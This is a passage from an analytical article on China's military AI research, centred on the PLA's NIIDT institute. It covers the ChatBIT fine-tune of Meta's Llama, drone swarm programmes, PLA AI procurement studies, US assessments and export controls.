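The article became news on November 1, 2024, when two accounts of it appeared. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) was a Reuters report. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) was an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, the American research organization that publishes China Brief. The two accounts are not fully independent, since Reuters quotes Sunny Cheung as an expert. They also date the article differently, to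 March in Cheung's notes and to June in the Reuters report.

NIIDT's part in the project was probably small. Reuters links Geng and Li Weiwei to two AMS bodies, the Military Science Information Research Center and NIIDT, but does not make clear who belonged to which. The other authors came from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. Cheung attributes ChatBIT to AMS researchers and does not mention NIIDT. The first author, Zhang, is not one of the two Reuters places at the academy, and the model's name contains "BIT", the usual initials of the Beijing Institute of Technology. These facts fit a university project with one or two military co-authors at least as well as a project led by NIIDT.

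The researchers started from a version of Llama, the language model that Meta lets others download, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This was probably the first Llama, although Reuters calls it Llama 2 and Cheung also mentions Llama 2. Reuters gives its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Cheung cites the paper that introduced the first Llama, and his figure of one trillion tokens, or pieces of text, for the model's training also matches that version.

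They then fine-tuned it, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller, specialized collection of text, in this case 100,000 military dialogue records. Cheung cites their article in his discussion of low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power because it adds small sets of numbers to a model's layers instead of retraining the whole model. If they used it, a modest university laboratory could have done the project.

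Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most such models. The comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning normally takes far less data than the original training, but her doubt about what the researchers had achieved is reasonable. A small set of dialogues can teach a model military vocabulary and a style of answering, but it is unlikely to make the model much better at reasoning.

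The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on Llama, and reported that ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE. These are general measures of how closely a model's wording matches a reference text, although Cheung calls them "military-relevant benchmarks". A model trained on military dialogues would probably do well on them even if its judgment were no better than Vicuna's. Neither Cheung nor Reuters gives the scores.

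In the paper's examples, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. ChatBIT also gave the fuller explanation of a Chinese concept for measuring how much a weapon adds to combat power. A specialized chatbot ought to do better than a general one on questions like these.

Vicuna's developers claimed that their model was about 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. Some readers applied that figure to ChatBIT, an easy mistake because Reuters wrote that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90% as capable". ChatBIT beat Vicuna on word overlap in one subject, which doesn't show how it would compare with GPT-4.

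Cheung, who sees the case as a serious warning, told Reuters that it was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to use open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. In his own analysis, he writes that such adaptations are improving China's defense capabilities, and that the AMS researchers considered ChatBIT ready for military question-answering, situational analysis and operational support. His claim that the PLA is interested in open models is well supported, and he also cites Llama research by two state arms companies. His claim about capabilities goes further than the evidence, because the researchers did not say whether ChatBIT had entered service and described strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore in the future.

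Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had few means of enforcing them, since anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it on their own computers. Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". China's defense ministry, the institutions and the researchers did not respond to Reuters. Cheung compares restrictions like Meta's to "paper tigers" and calls for stronger oversight.

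## How much the institute matters: Western analysts and governments

Western analysts have written far more about the AMS and the PLA's overall use of AI than about NIIDT. Their work still helps in judging the institute's importance because it covers what reformers wanted from the AMS, which other organizations do similar research, and how much of that research has reached the forces.

### The academy as an incubator

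In May 2018, soon after NIIDT's first centers opened, Kania suggested that the AMS could become an "incubator" of new technology as the PLA sought an advantage in future wars. Wuthnow quoted her with approval in China Brief, but he thought technical projects like NIIDT's would have continued without the reorganization. He judged the merger mainly by whether it would bring new technology into doctrine, and in early 2019 he saw little sign of that.

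His contacts at the academy suggested that researchers still worked mostly within their own communities, at scattered sites in and outside Beijing. There were few examples of cooperation between institutes. He warned that technological progress could remain in "ivory towers" if nothing changed. He made this assessment less than two years after the merger, which is very little time to change how several large organizations work.

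Wuthnow suggested looking for three signs of progress: institutes moving closer together, media praise for good examples of cooperation, and publications by experts from different institutes. New doctrine would be better evidence than any of these, but he expected it to be classified.

The ChatBIT article is arguably a weak example of the third sign, since its military authors had ties to both NIIDT and the academy's information center. But the information center is not one of the academy's eight institutes, and the article is about a chatbot, not doctrine. A paper on swarm tactics by NIIDT engineers and War Institute strategists would be much closer to what Wuthnow had in mind.

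AI has at least become a common subject outside the technical institutes. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, an American research organization, found one or two articles a month in PLA Daily on using AI to strengthen "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The articles' writers worked for organizations including an AMS consultation center on strategy, NUDT, the National Defense University and combat brigades. This shows that military thinkers are interested in AI, but not that they work with NIIDT's engineers.

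### From research to weapons

In April 2020, Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded an "AI weapon". The PLA's 2011 official dictionary defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to automatically pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets. Some systems came close. The PLA had reportedly converted old tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy, and Chinese arms companies were trying to make missiles better at recognizing their targets.

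Kania also warned that nobody can tell how autonomous a weapon is just by looking at it, and that the PLA's capabilities very likely went well beyond what open sources show. Her finding therefore describes the public evidence in 2020 and doesn't rule out that such a weapon existed.

Analysts now have much more to look at. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. But the following month, Nouwens (2025) concluded in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that it was still impossible to measure accurately how far the PLA had built AI into its current forces.

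The RAND review reached a similar conclusion about swarms. Wang and colleagues read more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA ties, dating from January 2024 to July 2025, along with news reports and officers' statements. They found accounts of units in several regions using AI to manage logistics, but only conceptual discussion of swarms and faster combat decisions, with no evidence of concrete use.

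The journal articles on swarms covered problems such as planning routes, keeping formation and dividing tasks, some of which the micROS team was working on in 2016. Other articles were about the shortage of real-world data and the need for better communication between unmanned systems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that journals may not reflect what units actually do. Secrecy could also explain part of the pattern, since the PLA has less reason to hide a smart warehouse than a working swarm.

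Better evidence came from NUDT in January 2026. China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, reported on January 20 that a single soldier could control more than 200 of the university's drones. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, an Asia Society newsletter, describe a system that launches many drones in a short time. Its algorithms then assign the tasks, and the drones switch between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. Wang and colleagues cite a CCTV program from the same month as evidence that NUDT was testing its algorithms on physical aircraft.

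A television report is a poor guide to performance, and neither account of the tests explains how the drones coped with jamming, how many failed or which decisions the soldier had to make. The word "swarm" may also overstate what the drones can do. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls "single operator, multi-platform" a better description of current technology. NUDT's system goes somewhat further than that if the drones really do divide the work among themselves.

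The test also suggests that NIIDT is not the only PLA institution working on swarms. NUDT evidently still has a substantial swarm program, even though several micROS developers left for NIIDT.

### Contracts

Procurement records give a different view of who matters in Chinese military AI. For CSET's 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to identify relevant notices, and a person settled disagreements between the two methods. Their broad definition of "AI-related" included data processing and hardware that might support AI, as well as AI software.

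In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more and sorted them into three groups:

| Type of supplier | Total value of contracts with a published price | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

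Companies reporting no state ownership together won the most contracts, 764, but eleven of the top fifteen individual winners were older institutions with defense ties: seven state arms companies, three universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main civilian research organization. The academy and its affiliates won 92 contracts. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90.

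The three universities were Northwestern Polytechnical University, Beihang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, where some of ChatBIT's authors worked. All three are among the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities that work closely with the PLA but answer to a civilian ministry. Northwestern Polytechnical won 33 contracts, the most of the seven.

McFaul and colleagues mention neither NIIDT nor the AMS in their discussion of suppliers. This is very weak evidence about the institute's importance, because the AMS is part of the PLA, which was the buyer in most of these notices. A military laboratory can have a large budget and important projects without ever bidding for a contract. The study doesn't break down the buyers by unit, so it doesn't show how much NIIDT spends.

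The published contracts also cover only a small part of China's military spending, and they exclude classified purchases. The 2,090 notices that included a price totaled $535.5 million, while estimates of China's military spending run to several hundred billion dollars a year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16 percent increase, but their figures work out to 20 percent.

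In another CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. Most of those they reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. They interpret this as a sign of experimentation and quick prototyping. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, which is close to NIIDT's interests.

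Readers cannot tell from the report whether NIIDT issued that request or any other. Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents because the documents are sensitive and no longer online. They also leave most requests about robots and autonomous vehicles, the ones most likely to involve the institute, for later studies.

A tender also doesn't prove that the PLA bought anything. In November 2024, the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters reviewed the tender a year later and could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled it (Taipei Times, 2025).

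CSET's earlier work is now mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues cite its 2021 study of how the PLA was adopting AI as evidence of PLA investment in predicting when equipment will need repair. In 2024, CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined writings by Chinese strategists and defense academics. It noted that the PLA had issued no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and kept its definition of the term deliberately vague. Without such guidance, it is hard to know what role the PLA's leaders have in mind for a research institute like NIIDT.

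### Other organizations in the field

NIIDT works alongside many other organizations. The CMC has its own Science and Technology Commission, which helps to set priorities for defense research across the PLA. Below that level, several universities and companies work on problems close to the institute's own. The contracts in this table are ones that McFaul and colleagues describe:

| Organization | Type | Public evidence of work on swarms |
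|---|---|---|
| NIIDT | Military research institute | micROS software and conference papers |
| NUDT | Military university | Drone test shown on television in January 2026 |
| CETC | State arms company | Drones and software for swarming |
| Harbin Engineering University | One of the Seven Sons | Contract for a model to reassign missions within underwater drone swarms |
| Tsinghua University | Civilian university | Contract for a prototype based on cooperation among several agents |
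| Beijing University of Technology | Civilian university | Contract for swarm navigation hardware |

Companies appear to be closest to a finished product. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes a launch vehicle with CETC's logo that carries 48 fixed-wing drones, and a separate command vehicle that can reportedly manage 96. SlashGear is a consumer technology site and relies partly on Chinese state television, so these numbers may be unreliable. Still, a vehicle that has appeared at an air show is further along than a programming framework in a conference paper.

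Other organizations also started earlier than NIIDT in some areas. According to Kania, an institute of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state missile maker, began working on deep learning for target recognition in 2015. NIIDT took its present form two years later. Kania also names an NUDT laboratory that specializes in precision guidance and automatic target recognition.

NIIDT's most distinctive feature is its parent organization, the AMS, which writes the PLA's doctrine. CETC can build a swarm and NUDT can test one, but neither writes doctrine. NIIDT could have more influence than its publications suggest if its engineers regularly work with the AMS's doctrine writers. Otherwise, it is one capable laboratory among many. Wuthnow's question from 2019 is therefore more important to assessing the institute than any count of contracts.

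### The US government's view

The US Department of War published *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, its annual report to Congress on the Chinese military, on December 23, 2025. The department writes that China continues to speed up its development of military AI, and that the PLA has tried to apply lessons about autonomous platforms from the war in Ukraine to its forces and training. It also writes that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

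In passages of the report quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), officials write that Chinese language models narrowed the gap with the leading American ones in 2024. The officials list three military uses: writing code for cyber operations, tailoring fake content for influence operations, and answering questions to help commanders make decisions, which ChatBIT was an early attempt to do.

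The officials also write that military-civil fusion ensures "robust, continuous support" from China's companies and universities for military research. McFaul and colleagues found many newer companies and civilian universities winning PLA contracts, but they consider it unclear whether the policy is responsible. Chinese technology companies grew enormously over the same period and might have looked for military customers even without the policy.

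These are judgments about the PLA as a whole. They support the view that NIIDT works in fields its superiors care about, but they don't show how much the institute has contributed.

### Export controls and joint research

The US government tries to limit the PLA's access to American technology partly through the Entity List. Exporters need a license to send many American products and technologies to the organizations on it. Several of the PLA's AI suppliers are on the list, including CETC's 54th Research Institute, which won seven of the contracts in CSET's data. The US added another CETC institute, in Nanjing, to the list in December 2022, and that institute won five contracts over the next two years. The list is meant to cut off suppliers' access to American technology, not their sales in China, so these contracts don't show that it has failed.

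Changes of ownership can make such a list harder to apply. The US government listed iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, in 2019. Two years later, iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in a subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. iFlytek Digital later won 20 PLA contracts, more than any other company reporting no state ownership. McFaul and colleagues write that the vast majority of such companies, and of the research institutions in their data, face no US sanctions. McFaul and colleagues do not discuss the sanctions status of NIIDT, the AMS or the Tianjin center.

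Probasco and colleagues argue for keeping export controls tight. They found evidence that the PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips and using Chinese language models trained on American hardware. A laboratory like NIIDT could benefit from American chips by using such models, without buying any chips itself.

Export controls are less useful for regulating joint research, because the US rules generally exempt published results. Universities and funding agencies have more influence over it. In September 2024, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that federal research money had gone to people and institutions with close ties to China's defense sector, partly because those ties were hard to see. The University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended one with Tsinghua.

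McFaul and colleagues recommend detailed risk assessments based on evidence about each institution, rather than blanket restrictions on work with Chinese universities. They warn that blanket restrictions could disrupt productive research and weaken American science, and could cut American researchers off from international networks if allies didn't adopt similar rules.

Such assessments can miss a lot. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates the military ties of Chinese universities. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts in CSET's data, it rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and had no entry for the other eight. East China Normal University, which it rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles understand their surroundings.

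NIIDT is an easier case than any of these universities because it is a military laboratory, so a foreign partner doesn't have to guess whether the PLA might benefit. The best argument for allowing joint papers is that anyone can read them, including PLA researchers who had no part in the work, but this doesn't apply to the code, advice and training that collaborators also share and may never publish.

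There is little evidence of Western collaboration with the institute. The main example, the report on the anti-drone competition, is weak evidence of joint work. A Western researcher could also work with the institute's staff without realizing it, because the English names of NIIDT and the Tianjin center vary so much.
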